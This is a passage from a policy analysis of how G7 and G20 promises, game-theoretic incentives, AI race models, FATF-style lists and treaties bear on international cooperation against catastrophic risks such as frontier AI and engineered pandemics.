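To estimate the effect of a summit, researchers would have to work out what members would have done without it. They could compare members with similar countries that made no promise, or trace how officials reached a decision and look for the point where the summit changed it. The Global Governance Program warns that, without such tracing, nobody can assume a G7 or G20 promise fully caused what a government did afterwards.

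Its own method of estimating impact from compliance is much simpler, multiplying each member's compliance score by the size of its economy. For the G20's emergency summit on Covid-19 in March 2020, this gives the United States, which scored 59%, roughly three times the impact of Germany, which scored 95%. The calculation reflects the greater importance of large countries, but it describes what a country could contribute and does not measure whether anything changed.

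### When one failure is enough

Average compliance is a reasonably good measure when members' efforts add up. If seven governments pay into the Pandemic Fund and an eighth does not, the fund has less money but can still train health workers, and the other members can pay more to cover the gap.

For some dangers, the least careful member may determine the outcome. Suppose G7 members promised to stop companies from releasing AI models that could help someone make a pandemic virus, and seven members passed and enforced strict laws while the eighth did nothing. A virus made with help from a model released in the eighth would spread to the other seven regardless of their laws. The formula would still give a score of 88%, the same as for helping small firms adopt AI. If one of the G20's 21 members did nothing and the rest complied fully, the score would be 95%.

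It also matters which member fails. A government with no advanced AI company on its territory can easily earn full marks for controlling such companies, and its rating counts as much in the average as the American one. For this kind of danger, the public learns more from the lowest rating and the name of the member that received it than from the average. It would also help to know how often every member complies fully. In the latest reports, all members did so on four of the G7's 20 promises and none of the G20's 13.

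A low score is therefore more informative than a high one, because it shows that at least some members probably did not act, although missing evidence can make the failure look worse than it was. Members can score high and still leave a gap large enough to cause a catastrophe.

Even if every member scored +1, some laboratories might still be breaking the rules. The Toronto analysts work from public information, so they can confirm that a government passed a law on dangerous research or frontier AI, but they cannot tell whether every laboratory obeyed it. Checking that would require inspectors with a right to enter.

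## Why do states that share a danger fail to bind themselves against it?

A state bears the full burden of its own restraint but shares the benefit with every other state. It can therefore want every state to hold back and still refuse to do so itself. Theory and laboratory experiments suggest that this problem is worst when nobody knows how much restraint is enough, as is usual with existential risks. Short political terms, rivalry and secrecy make it worse. States have sometimes overcome the problem, mostly when the outcome depended on only a few countries or when restraint required little sacrifice.

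### Four kinds of shared danger

Protection from a global catastrophe is what economists call a public good, because one country's safety takes nothing away from another's and nobody can shut out a country that did not pay. Every country therefore has a reason to free ride by letting the others pay. No world government can tax states the way a national government can tax its free riders.

Some dangers make cooperation harder than others. The economist Scott Barrett sorted public goods by whose efforts count, in a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006). AI Impacts (2016), a research project on the future of AI, reproduces a later version from Barrett's book *Why Cooperate?*. Four of its types cover most catastrophic risks:

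| Type | Success depends on | Example | Agreement needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single effort | The most capable country or group | Deflecting an asteroid | Who acts and who pays |
| Weakest link | The least careful country | Keeping an engineered virus contained | Minimum standards everywhere, with help for poorer countries |
| Total effort | The sum of what all countries do | Avoiding extreme climate change | A treaty that shares out the cuts and gives countries a reason to make them |
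| Mutual restraint | Countries not doing something | Avoiding nuclear war | A treaty or a strong norm, with some cost for breaking it |

An asteroid is the easiest case. If one rich country would lose more from the impact than a deflection mission costs, it has good reason to pay for the mission alone.

Weakest-link efforts can struggle even when their benefits far exceed their costs. The campaign to eradicate smallpox needed about $100 million in international aid and saved the world roughly $1.35 billion a year. Yet governments gave very little beyond their compulsory contributions, and the campaign nearly failed. Barrett expects a similar problem with deliberately released diseases. Governments tend to spend too much of their money on vaccine stockpiles, which protect the country that owns them, rather than on preventing a release, which protects everyone.

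When the result depends on the total effort of all countries, one country's refusal does not ruin it but can undo some of what the others achieve. For example, when one group of countries limits pollution, some of the polluting industry moves to countries that don't.

Mutual restraint needs little money, but a state may have to give up a weapon or technology it badly wants. AI Impacts places AI under two types. Working out how to make a very powerful system safe depends on the best single effort, because one team's solution could serve everyone. Not racing to build the system before anyone has that solution requires mutual restraint. This suggests that governments will find it easier to agree on funding safety research than on slowing down.

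### Ten states and one catastrophe

A small example shows how much depends on what states know. Suppose each of ten states loses 1 if it restrains itself. If too few do, a catastrophe follows and every state loses 5.

Suppose first that eight of the ten states must restrain themselves to avert the danger, and that all ten know this. If exactly eight do, none of them gains by stopping, because it would save 1 and lose 5. The other two have no reason to join, since they are already safe without restraining themselves. The arrangement therefore holds without a court or an inspector.

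The opposite outcome, in which no state restrains itself, is just as stable, because a state that starts alone gives up 1 and still loses 5. The states have to agree on which eight will act and trust one another to do it, and a summit is quite good for that.

Now suppose that the number needed is equally likely to be anything from one to ten. Each extra state that restrains itself lowers the chance of catastrophe by ten percentage points. To that state, the reduction is worth

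0.1 × 5 = 0.5

but restraint costs it 1. The calculation is the same whether none of the others restrain themselves or all nine do. Every state therefore refuses, the catastrophe happens, and each loses 5. If all ten had restrained themselves, each would have lost only 1.

Restraint leaves a state 0.5 worse off than refusing, so any penalty above 0.5 for refusing makes restraint the better choice. If the penalty works, nobody ever has to impose it. But someone must be able to impose it, and a G7 or G20 communiqué gives nobody that power.

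The other states could instead threaten to abandon their own restraint if one refuses. Barrett argues that such threats become less credible as the number of countries grows, and the example shows why. If nine states keep their restraint when the tenth refuses, each gives up 1 and faces a one-in-ten chance of losing 5, an expected loss of 1.5. If they all abandon restraint to punish the tenth, each loses 5, so the tenth can guess that they won't.

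Narrowing the uncertainty would help. If the states knew that the number needed was seven, eight or nine, with equal chances, the ninth state to restrain itself would remove a one-in-three risk of losing 5. Removing that risk is worth about 1.7, which is more than the cost. In this example, restraint can hold with up to four equally likely possibilities.

A larger catastrophe, in which each state lost more than 10, would also make restraint the better choice, even with the original uncertainty. One might therefore expect states to act alone against extinction, which is much worse than any ordinary loss. In *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, Barrett (2013) considers an argument by the economist Martin Weitzman that implies an unlimited expected loss from the worst climate outcomes. Barrett writes that if governments accepted this argument, each would put its economy on a "climate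 war" footing whatever the others did.

Governments don't behave this way. One reason is that they don't treat any loss as unlimited. Another is that a single state may have very little effect on the risk. If its restraint lowered the chance of catastrophe by only one in a thousand, it would be worthwhile for that state only if the catastrophe would harm it more than a thousand times as much as the restraint would.

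### The same choice in the laboratory

Researchers have tested this reasoning by paying people to play similar games. In 2008 the biologist Manfred Milinski and colleagues gave each of six players €40. In each of ten rounds, a player could put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund. If the fund reached €120, the players kept whatever they had left. If it fell short, each had a 90% chance of losing everything.

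If every player had paid €2 each round, each would have been guaranteed €20 at the end, while players in a group that paid nothing would have kept an average of €4. Only five of the ten groups in this version reached the target. Barrett thinks this was mainly because the players, unlike governments, could not communicate.

Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, allowed players limited communication. They recruited 400 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany and put them in groups of ten. Each student received €11 to spend on up to 20 chips. The first ten cost €0.10 each and the next ten €1 each. For every chip anyone bought, each group member received €0.05. If the group bought too few chips, each member lost €15, or in some games a random amount between €10 and €20. Each student also had a separate €20 to cover any losses.

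Before buying, each student proposed a target for the group and pledged a number of chips, but neither was binding. Leaders at a summit do much the same when they announce a common goal and national promises.

When students knew that their group needed 150 chips to avoid the catastrophe, 18 of 20 groups bought enough. Making the size of the loss uncertain did not make groups less successful. In each of the two groups that failed, one student bought far fewer chips than promised.

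When the number of chips needed could be anything from 100 to 200, all 20 groups suffered the catastrophe. Sixteen had bought too few chips to have any chance of avoiding it, and the other four had at most a one-in-five chance. An extra €1 chip could reduce a student's own expected loss by only 15 cents. In the version with a fixed €15 loss, groups on average proposed 166 chips, pledged 158 and bought 77. They pledged more than groups that knew the threshold but bought about half as many chips as those groups did.

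A follow-up tested how narrow the uncertainty has to be. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, calculated that cooperation should fail once the range of possible thresholds was wider than about 16 chips. Their results, from ten groups for each range, fit the prediction well:

| Chips needed | Groups certain to avoid catastrophe | Students who bought at least what they pledged |
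|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145–155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140–160 | None | 55% |
| 135–165 | None | 46% |
| 100–200 | None | 18% |

The first and last rows match the 2012 results exactly and probably come from the same games, so only three of the follow-up's five cases are new. The important finding is the drop between the second and third rows, where a modest increase in uncertainty ended the groups' success.

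Scientists might one day narrow the range of possible thresholds for climate change, although Barrett and Dannenberg warn that early signs of a tipping point may come too late to act on. Nobody can yet say at what level of capability people would lose control of advanced AI, or how many developers would have to stop short of it. However, earlier experiments summarised in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* suggest that players cooperate more when they fear an uncertain threshold than when there is none. Warnings about catastrophe may therefore do some good even when they don't produce enough action.

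### Are students like governments?

The experiments test the incentives well but are poor forecasts of what governments will do. The students were anonymous, had equal amounts of money and played the real game once, for a few euros, after practising with other partners. Governments know one another, meet every year and can link agreement on one subject to agreement on another, which should make cooperation easier. They also differ greatly in wealth and in what they would lose. Hurlstone, a psychologist who has reviewed these experiments, lists such differences among the factors that affect whether groups succeed.

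Governments also act on behalf of other people. *Extortionate strategies dominate the climate change game* (Milinski, 2015) came somewhat closer to this situation by dividing 18 players into six "countries" of three. Extortionate strategies, in which a player gets others to pay the larger share, did best. This resembles what happens in climate talks, although a group of three students is very different from an electorate.

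Theory predicted that the students would buy no chips when the threshold was very uncertain, but most bought some, often the ten cheap ones, so they were not simply selfish. Governments might likewise take only the cheap measures, for example by funding research on AI safety but refusing to delay a profitable model.

### What the example leaves out

In the example, the states give something up and benefit at almost the same time. Real politicians often have to give something up now for a benefit that arrives after they have left office. Some of the people who benefit may not yet be born, so they cannot vote or offer anything in return. Day (2024), in a United Nations University paper on how global institutions could better handle catastrophic risks, argues that elections make democracies especially prone to favour the present. Laboratory evidence suggests that voters favour it too. In another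 of Milinski's experiments, players cooperated less when their reward came weeks later, and less again when the benefit went to future generations, according to the Max Planck Society's *People don't put a high value on climate protection*.

People also judge a danger partly by whether they remember something like it. Anna Dreber, who wrote a commentary on Milinski's 2008 experiment, told the news agency IPS that groups that failed could learn to do better by playing again. States could not learn from extinction this way, because no one would survive it.

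The example also assumes that all the states believe the same odds. Suppose one of the eight states needed for safety thinks there is only a one-in-ten chance that the danger is real. It then expects to lose 0.5 instead of 5, so it won't give up 1 to prevent the danger, even though the others depend on it. A government can refuse for this reason without being selfish or short-sighted. Day points out that major policy changes usually follow decades of research, and that even after 40 years of climate science, governments at the 2023 UN climate conference could not agree to phase out fossil fuels. AI is developing much too fast for governments to wait for that kind of evidence.

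Finally, some states want an advantage over a rival. A government may accept a risk to its own people if it believes the technology would give it a lasting military or economic lead, or deny one to an enemy. By holding back, it would give up the chance of that advantage as well as money.

### Checking who has kept the bargain

A penalty works only if other states can detect a refusal. In the ten-state example, a penalty just above 0.5 is enough if refusal is always detected. If a state that refuses has only a one-in-four chance of being caught, the penalty must be above 2. As refusal becomes easier to hide, the necessary penalty soon exceeds what other governments would be willing to impose.

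The United States and the Soviet Union first tried to stop nuclear testing by pausing it while they negotiated a treaty, after both had hurried through many last tests. *Working with the Adversary* (2023), a study by the American research organisation CNA, records that the pause lasted almost three years and survived a change of US president. But the two sides doubted whether they could verify a permanent ban, and people at home pressed for more tests. The Soviet Union ended the pause by resuming tests in September 1961.

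A large nuclear explosion is hard to conceal, but a laboratory working on a dangerous virus may look much like one developing a vaccine, and an AI company can keep a powerful model inside its own buildings. Inspectors would need to see equipment, records and perhaps the model itself, which could expose military or commercial secrets. A state may therefore be willing to keep a promise but refuse the inspections that would prove it had.

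### The race to the precipice

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between several teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a level of skill and chooses how careful to be, from 0 to 1. Care slows a team down, so the team with the highest score for skill minus care finishes first. The winner's level of care is also the chance that its AI is safe, so a level of 0.8 leaves a 20% chance of disaster for everyone.

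The teams also differ in enmity, which is how much they mind losing. A team with an enmity of 0 is as happy for a rival to build a safe AI as to build one itself, while a team with an enmity of 1 regards a rival's safe victory as no better than a disaster.

When two teams know each other's skill, the most care the leader can take equals its lead divided by the enmity between them. If it were more careful, the other team would prefer to cut corners and overtake it. With a lead of 0.3 and enmity at its maximum of 1, the leader's care is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70%. If enmity falls to 0.5, the leader can raise its care to 0.6, and the chance of disaster drops to 40%. If enmity is 0.3 or lower, the leader can be completely careful, because the other team would rather lose to a safe winner than win by cutting corners.

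The danger can increase with the number of teams, the enmity between them and, more surprisingly, how much they know about each other's progress. A team that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to take less care, while one that cannot see its rivals may be more cautious.

However, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), which reviews later race models, reports that hidden capabilities make a slower pace harder to sustain. The two findings are compatible because knowing a rival's strength can encourage a race when there is no agreement, but once states have agreed to slow down, each needs to know whether the others are doing so. A race can make this harder to know. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that racing encourages secrecy and makes it harder for the United States and China to work together on safety.

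There is some evidence that people behave as the model suggests. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that players who were losing chose unsafe development more often. Players also responded to their opponent's last move, so their choices did not simply reflect their appetite for risk. The game was simplified, but the result suggests that an agreement is most at risk from the state that thinks it is losing.

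### Does AI development have to be a race?

In the model, the first team to finish wins nearly everything. If instead several countries can build similar systems within months of one another, or if the leader shares the benefits, coming second is less disastrous and teams have less reason to cut corners.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is more pessimistic. It argues that a catastrophe would hit both sides no matter who caused it, so the risk doesn't affect how each side compares winning with losing. Only the fear of coming second remains, so both sides race. This argument holds if a state believes its rival will press on regardless. If the rival might slow down in return, the risk of catastrophe matters again, because a state's own decision can reduce it.

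In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue that restraint can be in a country's own interest when others might race for artificial general intelligence, or AI that can match people at most mental work. Supporters of racing think it is the best choice whatever the other side does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that racing makes the opponent more likely to race, raises the risk for the country that does it, and may bring smaller benefits than supporters think.

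*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) supports the same conclusion with a two-country model. Winning safely is worth 1, and losing safely is worth 1 minus the size of the winner's advantage. If the advantage is 0.1, losing safely is worth 0.9, and the expected loss from a race that added a 15% chance of losing everything would be greater than the gain from winning. If the advantage is 0.9, racing may well be worth the risk. Much of the disagreement about AI races is about how large the winner's advantage would be.

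Cooperation also depends on the level of danger. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two companies that can each choose any speed from a complete pause to a full race. When the danger is low, racing is stable, and it can remain stable even if safety research nearly keeps pace with development. High enough danger rules out permanent racing in this kind of model, because even a selfish company would rather slow down.

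I find these objections strong enough to reject the idea that a race is inevitable, but they don't show that states will avoid one.

### When restraint can work

The outcome of the ten-state example changes if there are only two states. Suppose that preventing catastrophe is equally likely to require restraint from one state or from both. Each state's restraint then lowers the chance of catastrophe by 50 percentage points, which is worth 2.5 to that state, and the state gives up only 1. Both will restrain themselves even without a penalty for refusing, although they don't know how many states are needed.

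*Collapse, social tipping dynamics, and framing climate change* makes a similar point about large polluters such as China and the United States. If the world cannot avoid crossing a threshold without them, each has good reason to act once it is confident that enough others will. The same could be true of frontier AI, where these two countries also matter most, although it is unclear whether either government wants an agreement.

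Threats are also more believable when few states are involved. If two countries share a polluted lake, each can promise to clean up only while the other does. Neither gains much by cleaning alone, so each can expect the other to stop if it cheats. States that deal with each other year after year have more to lose from being caught cheating, unless the first violation causes the catastrophe.

Shared fear has helped too. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, even when a nuclear-armed country was fighting one without nuclear weapons. AI Impacts attributes this partly to a taboo that grew from a shared understanding of what nuclear war would mean, and suggests that a similar taboo might be possible for the most dangerous AI. That taboo would need a clear definition of what it forbids. Everyone would know if a country dropped a nuclear bomb, but governments have not agreed on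 what a company would have to do to break an AI taboo.

Larger groups can succeed when restraint requires little sacrifice. Nearly every country has ratified the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty against chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and the Global Priorities Project cites it as proof that states can resist free riding without a central enforcer. The treaty restricted trade with countries that stayed out, and richer members later paid poorer ones' extra costs. But Anomaly (2009), reviewing *Why Cooperate?*, cautions against crediting this design alone, because industry had fairly cheap substitutes for the chemicals. Fossil fuels were much harder to replace. A safer way to build advanced AI would likewise make an agreement much easier to reach if it took companies little time or money to adopt.

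## How does a summit promise become a standing body or a binding rule?

Most G7 and G20 promises that became lasting rules did so without a treaty. Leaders gave the work to an expert body, the experts wrote a standard, and governments put it into national law. The G7 took this approach to money laundering from 1989, and the G20 took it to bank stability from 2009. A minimum tax on large companies, which both forums backed in 2021, became law in dozens of countries before the United States won an exemption for its own firms. Treaties bind states more firmly but take years longer, and the evidence that they change what states do is weak outside trade and finance.

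### How a list puts pressure on a country

At their Paris summit in 1989, G7 leaders set up the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) to stop drug traffickers from hiding their profits in banks. They gave it one year. It published 40 recommendations in 1990, and governments kept renewing its mandate until ministers made it open-ended, as FATF (2019) announced. By then FATF was also working against the financing of terrorism and weapons of mass destruction.

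FATF has 40 members, including the most important financial centres, and other countries take part through regional groups, according to the Austrian Ministry of Finance's *Financial Action Task Force*. FATF (2026) counts more than 200 jurisdictions and observers in the whole network. No treaty obliges any of them to follow the recommendations. The pressure comes from a series of steps:

1. A government promises to apply the standards. For example, it makes banks find out who really owns an account and report suspicious payments.
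2. Experts from other countries read its laws, then visit to see whether anyone applies them.
3. If they find serious gaps, the country agrees to an action plan with deadlines and goes on the "grey list" of places under increased monitoring.
4. For the most serious cases FATF has a second list, often called the blacklist. It asks all countries to make their banks check dealings with these places more closely, or to take countermeasures against them.

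FATF cannot fine anyone, so enforcement depends on banks. The US Treasury tells American banks to consider FATF's position when they set their own policies (Newsroom America, *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List*, 2026). Partner banks in New York may then ask a bank in a listed country more questions, charge it more or close its account. Vietnam faces this risk too, though it is not one of FATF's 40 members. At the end of October, FATF took Monaco and three other countries off the grey list but put Vietnam on notice for slow reform (Ghosh and Strohecker, *FATF removes Bulgaria, Congo, Ivory Coast and Monaco from 'grey list'*, 2026).

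Researchers disagree about how much money a listed country loses. Morse (2019), in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*, found that banks moved resources away from listed states, and that listing greatly increased the number of states with laws against financing terrorism. Case-Ruchala and Nance (2021), in *FATF Blacklists Don't Work the Way You Think They Do*, questioned the finding about banks. Missing data had cut the main sample for that finding to ten countries, and the effect disappears when the other countries are included. Banks can also pay specialist firms to check individual customers, which gives them better information than a list of countries.

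Other studies do find a loss. Kida and Paetzold's IMF working paper, *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (2021), estimated a large fall in money coming into grey-listed countries. *Do Warnings Change Behavior* puts the fall at between 1.3% and 2.6% of a country's quarterly output. Some harm therefore seems likely, though its size is uncertain. The size may not matter much for FATF's purposes, because a finance minister who fears the list will change the law before anyone can measure the harm.

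The United States has great influence over FATF but does not simply use it against opponents. Bulgaria, a NATO ally, was on the grey list until October. A Lawfare review of Morse's later book on the subject calls FATF's review process "technocratic", and the listing of allies as well as rivals helps make that description credible.

The method has limits that matter for existential risk. Some governments pass the law but don't make every bank obey it, which is harder. A threat to raise the cost of banking works on governments that want foreign investment more than the forbidden activity, but North Korea has kept building nuclear weapons despite years of countermeasures.

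### The G20's board for financial stability

G20 leaders created the Financial Stability Board in London in April 2009, less than seven months after the American bank Lehman Brothers collapsed. They built it from the Financial Stability Forum, a smaller body that the G7 had set up in 1999, by widening its membership and strengthening its mandate.

The board's members are finance ministries, central banks and financial regulators, along with bodies such as the International Monetary Fund. The officials who agree a standard in Basel, where the board has its small staff, therefore often have to apply it at home. The board's charter says that it creates no legal rights or obligations, but members agree to let the others review how well they have carried out the standards.

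The Financial Stability Board's rule on failing banks is an example of how a standard becomes law. In 2008 governments rescued large banks with public money because the banks' own investors could not absorb the losses. G20 leaders asked the board for a solution in 2013. In 2015 it published a standard requiring the world's most important banks to have enough shares and suitable debt to absorb losses equal to 16% of their risk-adjusted assets by 2019 and 18% by 2022. Banks from emerging economies, which in practice meant Chinese ones, got until 2025 and 2028.

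Leaders endorsed the standard within days. The US Federal Reserve turned it into a binding rule at the end of 2016, and the European Union legislated in 2019, six years after the leaders' request. That is quick for a rule that cost banks money in so many countries. Giving Chinese banks later deadlines was probably worthwhile, since a standard that China rejected would have left out some of the world's largest banks.

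A government can still decide not to use the tools it has adopted. When Credit Suisse failed in March 2023, the Swiss authorities had a plan for making its investors bear the losses while the bank stayed open. Instead, they arranged a takeover by its rival UBS, backed by public guarantees.

### A minimum tax with a large exemption

A multinational company can cut its tax bill by recording profits in a country that barely taxes them. In June 2021, G7 finance ministers backed a minimum tax rate of 15%. By October, more than 130 governments had agreed to the plan in talks run by the OECD, and G20 leaders endorsed it in Rome that month. The minimum rate applies to groups with annual revenue of at least €750 million.

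If such a group makes €100 million in a country that taxes it at 5%, it owes another €10 million to reach the minimum, leaving aside some deductions. The country where it made the profit can collect this through a domestic top-up tax. If that country doesn't, the parent company's home country can collect the money. If neither does, other countries where the group operates can take a share. A tax haven that refused to join would lose the revenue without protecting the company from the tax, so it had a strong reason to adopt the tax itself.

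The European Union, Britain, Japan and many others passed laws to introduce the global minimum corporate tax, most of which began to apply in 2024. A companion plan to give countries more right to tax companies that sell to their residents needed a treaty, which governments failed to open for signature by their June 2024 deadline. Both plans came out of the same negotiations, but the one that could work through national law got much further.

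The United States helped design the minimum tax under President Biden, but Congress never adopted it. The country had its own, looser tax on American companies' foreign profits. On returning to office in 2025, President Trump declared that the deal had no force in the United States. Members of Congress then prepared a tax on investors from countries that applied the rules to American companies. In June 2025 the other G7 members agreed to exempt US-based groups, and Congress dropped the retaliatory tax.

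The wider group of 147 jurisdictions accepted the exemption on 5 January 2026, according to RegFollower. The stated reason is that American law already taxes these companies' profits robustly enough (Mayer Brown, a law firm, 2026). From 2026, their parent company's country and third countries no longer collect the top-up, but domestic top-up taxes still apply (EY, 2026). Ireland can therefore still bring the rate on profits an American company records there up to 15%, while profits recorded in a haven without such a tax are subject only to American rules. The European Union has confirmed that the exemption works within its own law, according to Fenwick's *What the OECD's Pillar Two Side-by-Side Safe Harbor Means for US Multinationals* (2026).

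Wolters Kluwer's *The Side-by-Side Package and the fate of the Global Minimum Tax* describes what other governments got in return, including a renewed commitment that the country where profits arise collects the tax first. RegFollower cites critics who see the package as a favour to powerful companies that will cost other countries billions. They are partly right, but most of the system survived. The more worrying lesson for AI is that, once the United States threatened to retaliate, an informal G7 promise was enough to loosen rules that members had already written into national law.

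### Could the same method work for existential risks?

All three efforts followed a scare or a crisis, whether over drug money, failing banks or the state of public finances after Covid-19. They had an expert body to write the details, and they used access to markets as leverage. Members could also pass the laws themselves. These conditions hold to very different degrees for the dangers that could kill a large part of humanity:

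| Condition | Frontier AI | Engineered pandemics | Nuclear arms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent crisis | A wave of cyberattacks, but no mass deaths | Covid-19, though interest has faded | Repeated alarms, no nuclear attack since 1945 |
| Expert body | National testing institutes and a new UN scientific panel | The World Health Organization, which does not inspect laboratories for weapons work | Inspectors for civilian nuclear material, not for the major powers' arsenals |
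| Market leverage | Strong over models on sale, weak over models that companies use internally | Good over suppliers of DNA and laboratory equipment | Very weak |
| Ability to legislate | Yes, over companies on a member's territory | Yes, over laboratories and suppliers | Only by limiting the government's own forces |

An AI body modelled on the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) could review whether each country requires developers to test for weapons risks and loss of control, then list the countries that don't. Companies and governments elsewhere might hesitate to buy models from a listed country, or to sell it advanced chips. The list would put pressure on a small country that hoped to attract careless developers, but much less on the United States or China, where most of the leading developers already are.

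Many members would also first have to write the laws. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that half of the 20 jurisdictions had no binding AI instrument of their own. France and Germany rely on EU law, and Japan has nothing binding that covers general-purpose models. The expert body would also need people who understand the newest systems. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), which draws lessons from arms agreements, suggests that such people may prefer an institution that also does useful research to one that only polices others.

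For engineered pandemics, the method is most promising when applied to companies that make DNA to order. Members could require these companies to check orders for dangerous sequences and refuse suspicious customers, and could allow their own laboratories to buy only from companies that do so. Reviews of countries' wider preparations are weaker than FATF's because governments mostly rate themselves or volunteer for outside review, as *Adoption of pandemic treaty is historic* points out. *Navigating Hurdles* reports a proposal by Faviero and colleagues to tie compliance to the International Monetary Fund's regular reviews of each economy. That would get finance ministers' attention, but the penalties would have to be for unsafe laboratories or missing plans, because a government that expects to be punished for an outbreak has a reason to hide it.

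Nuclear arms fit the precedents of FATF, the Financial Stability Board and the minimum tax least well. All three limit private companies, but no US or Russian regulator can order its own government to dismantle a warhead. A nuclear power that gives up warheads wants something in return from its rivals, and some assurance that they will deliver it. That requires a negotiated agreement, usually a treaty.

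### From a communiqué to a treaty

A summit can start this process but can't finish it. The Chemical Weapons Convention, although it did not begin at a G7 summit, is a good guide to the stages:

1. Governments agree on a mandate, which says what the talks are about and where they will take place. G7 or G20 leaders can supply the political push and a deadline, as the G7 did for the nuclear test ban in 1996.
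2. Diplomats negotiate in a forum that includes the other countries they need. The chemical weapons talks in Geneva lasted more than a decade.
3. Governments sign. In January 1993, 130 countries signed the convention in Paris. A signature signals that a government intends to join and obliges it not to undermine the treaty in the meantime, but the main duties do not yet apply.
4. Countries ratify, and the treaty enters into force when enough have done so. This convention needed 65 ratifications and took effect in April 1997.
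5. Parliaments change national law where the treaty requires it. The US Congress passed its law in October 1998.

It is hard to decide how many ratifications a treaty should need before it takes effect. A low number brings it into force sooner, but the countries that matter most may still be outside. The test ban treaty must be ratified by all 44 countries on a list, so any one of them can keep it from taking effect. The Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights needs only five ratifications, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes. The European Union, Britain and the United States have all signed it.

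Negotiators can also begin with a general treaty and add detail later. The World Health Organization's tobacco convention worked this way, and *The WHO FCTC's lessons for addressing the commercial determinants of health* recommends the approach for other subjects. But the convention's protocol on illegal tobacco, which countries adopted in 2012, did not take effect until 2018, and frontier AI developers have released several generations of models in less time than that.

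### Two thirds of the Senate

The US president can ratify a treaty only if two thirds of the senators present agree, which means 67 votes when all 100 attend. The nuclear test ban treaty failed in 1999 with 48 votes. New START passed in 2010 by 71 votes to 26, so a few more opponents could have stopped an agreement that mostly continued earlier limits.

Presidents have often avoided the two-thirds Senate vote that a treaty requires. Congress can instead approve an agreement by a simple majority in both houses, as it does for most trade deals and did in 1972 for the first agreement limiting American and Soviet missiles, although opponents in the Senate can usually insist on 60 votes. A president can also join an agreement alone if existing powers are enough to carry it out. Barack Obama joined the Paris climate agreement this way, and Trump was later able to leave it without asking Congress.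 This is hardly an option for nuclear arms, because US law generally requires a treaty or an act of Congress for any agreement that significantly limits American forces.

Congress could also pass a law without any international agreement, such as one requiring AI developers to report dangerous incidents, and other countries could pass similar laws. This would be quicker than a treaty. It can also be harder to undo, because repealing a law takes another vote in both houses. The Senate approved a treaty banning medium-range nuclear missiles by a huge majority in 1988, but Trump withdrew from it in 2019 without another vote.

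### Do treaties change what states do?

The broadest evidence comes from a 2022 synthesis by Hoffman and colleagues. According to Hoffman's summary for Democracy Without Borders, the team searched 11 databases, went through 24,096 records and found 224 studies that quantified a treaty's effects. They converted the results to a common statistical scale and combined them by subject.

Only treaties on trade and finance had measurable success in achieving their aims. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian matters, the sea and security did not, and a few seemed to make things worse. *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, Poirier and Hoffman's guide to the findings for policymakers, reports that enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion, was the only design feature associated with better results outside trade and finance. Complaint procedures, oversight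 and transparency made no detectable difference.

That finding is bad news for Britain's proposed Manchester Compact on AI, since two of its four guardrails are transparency and independent checks. But it may not apply to AI, because most of the treaties studied did not cover dangerous technology. A report on how a government treats prisoners may change little, while the discovery of a hidden missile can quickly change how its rivals act.

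*Strategies for achieving global collective action on antimicrobial resistance* helps to explain why trade is different. Each country in a trade agreement gives the others something they want, and can threaten to take it back from one that cheats. Human rights treaties involve no such exchange. In disarmament, every state cares whether another cheats, so inspection matters, but punishment is hard to arrange. The agencies that inspect nuclear and chemical sites can only report a violation to the UN Security Council, where a permanent member can block any response. *Governing dual-use technologies* cites Syria's use of chemical weapons as an example of this deadlock.

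The synthesis has one strength that such exercises often lack. The team had published its plan in advance, in *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, and listed enforcement and the number of countries among the things it would compare. It did not simply go looking for a pattern afterwards. There are still several reasons for caution:

- States choose which treaties to join. Those that would have behaved well anyway may sign first, which makes a treaty look effective, or repressive governments may sign for the credit, which makes it look harmful. Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, writing long before the synthesis, accepted that this is a real problem but argued that a treaty can attract willing states and also hold them to their word.
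- Few studies can measure the prevention of something rare. A treaty that stopped one nuclear war would be worth more than all the others together, and it might leave no trace in the data.
- An average hides successes. *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements* found that the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer increased research into substitutes for the banned chemicals. Cheap substitutes are a common explanation for its success, but the treaty seems to have helped create them.
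- The team did not compare treaties with informal promises. If a treaty on some subject has no measurable effect, a communiqué on the same subject may do no better.

The studies also found two patterns relevant to the G7 and G20: treaties from economic organisations such as the OECD worked better than those from UN agencies, and smaller groups of negotiators tended to get better results. Both patterns may largely reflect the subject matter, since economic organisations mostly negotiate about trade and finance, where treaties work anyway. Effects were also larger when a treaty was signed than when countries ratified it. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that the negotiation itself may produce much of the benefit. If so, a political agreement could bring some of that benefit without waiting for parliaments to ratify a treaty.

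### The case for soft law

In 2000, Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal made the best-known argument for leaving an agreement non-binding. They treat law as harder or softer along three dimensions, which *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2020) summarises as how precise the rules are, how strong the legal obligation is, and whether an outside body has authority to interpret and apply them.

FATF's standards are not legally binding, but they are detailed, and outsiders review each country against them. A treaty can have full legal force but clauses so vague that nobody could break them. Governments negotiating about AI could therefore get much of what they want from a precise standard and a serious review, even if they never agree on legal form.

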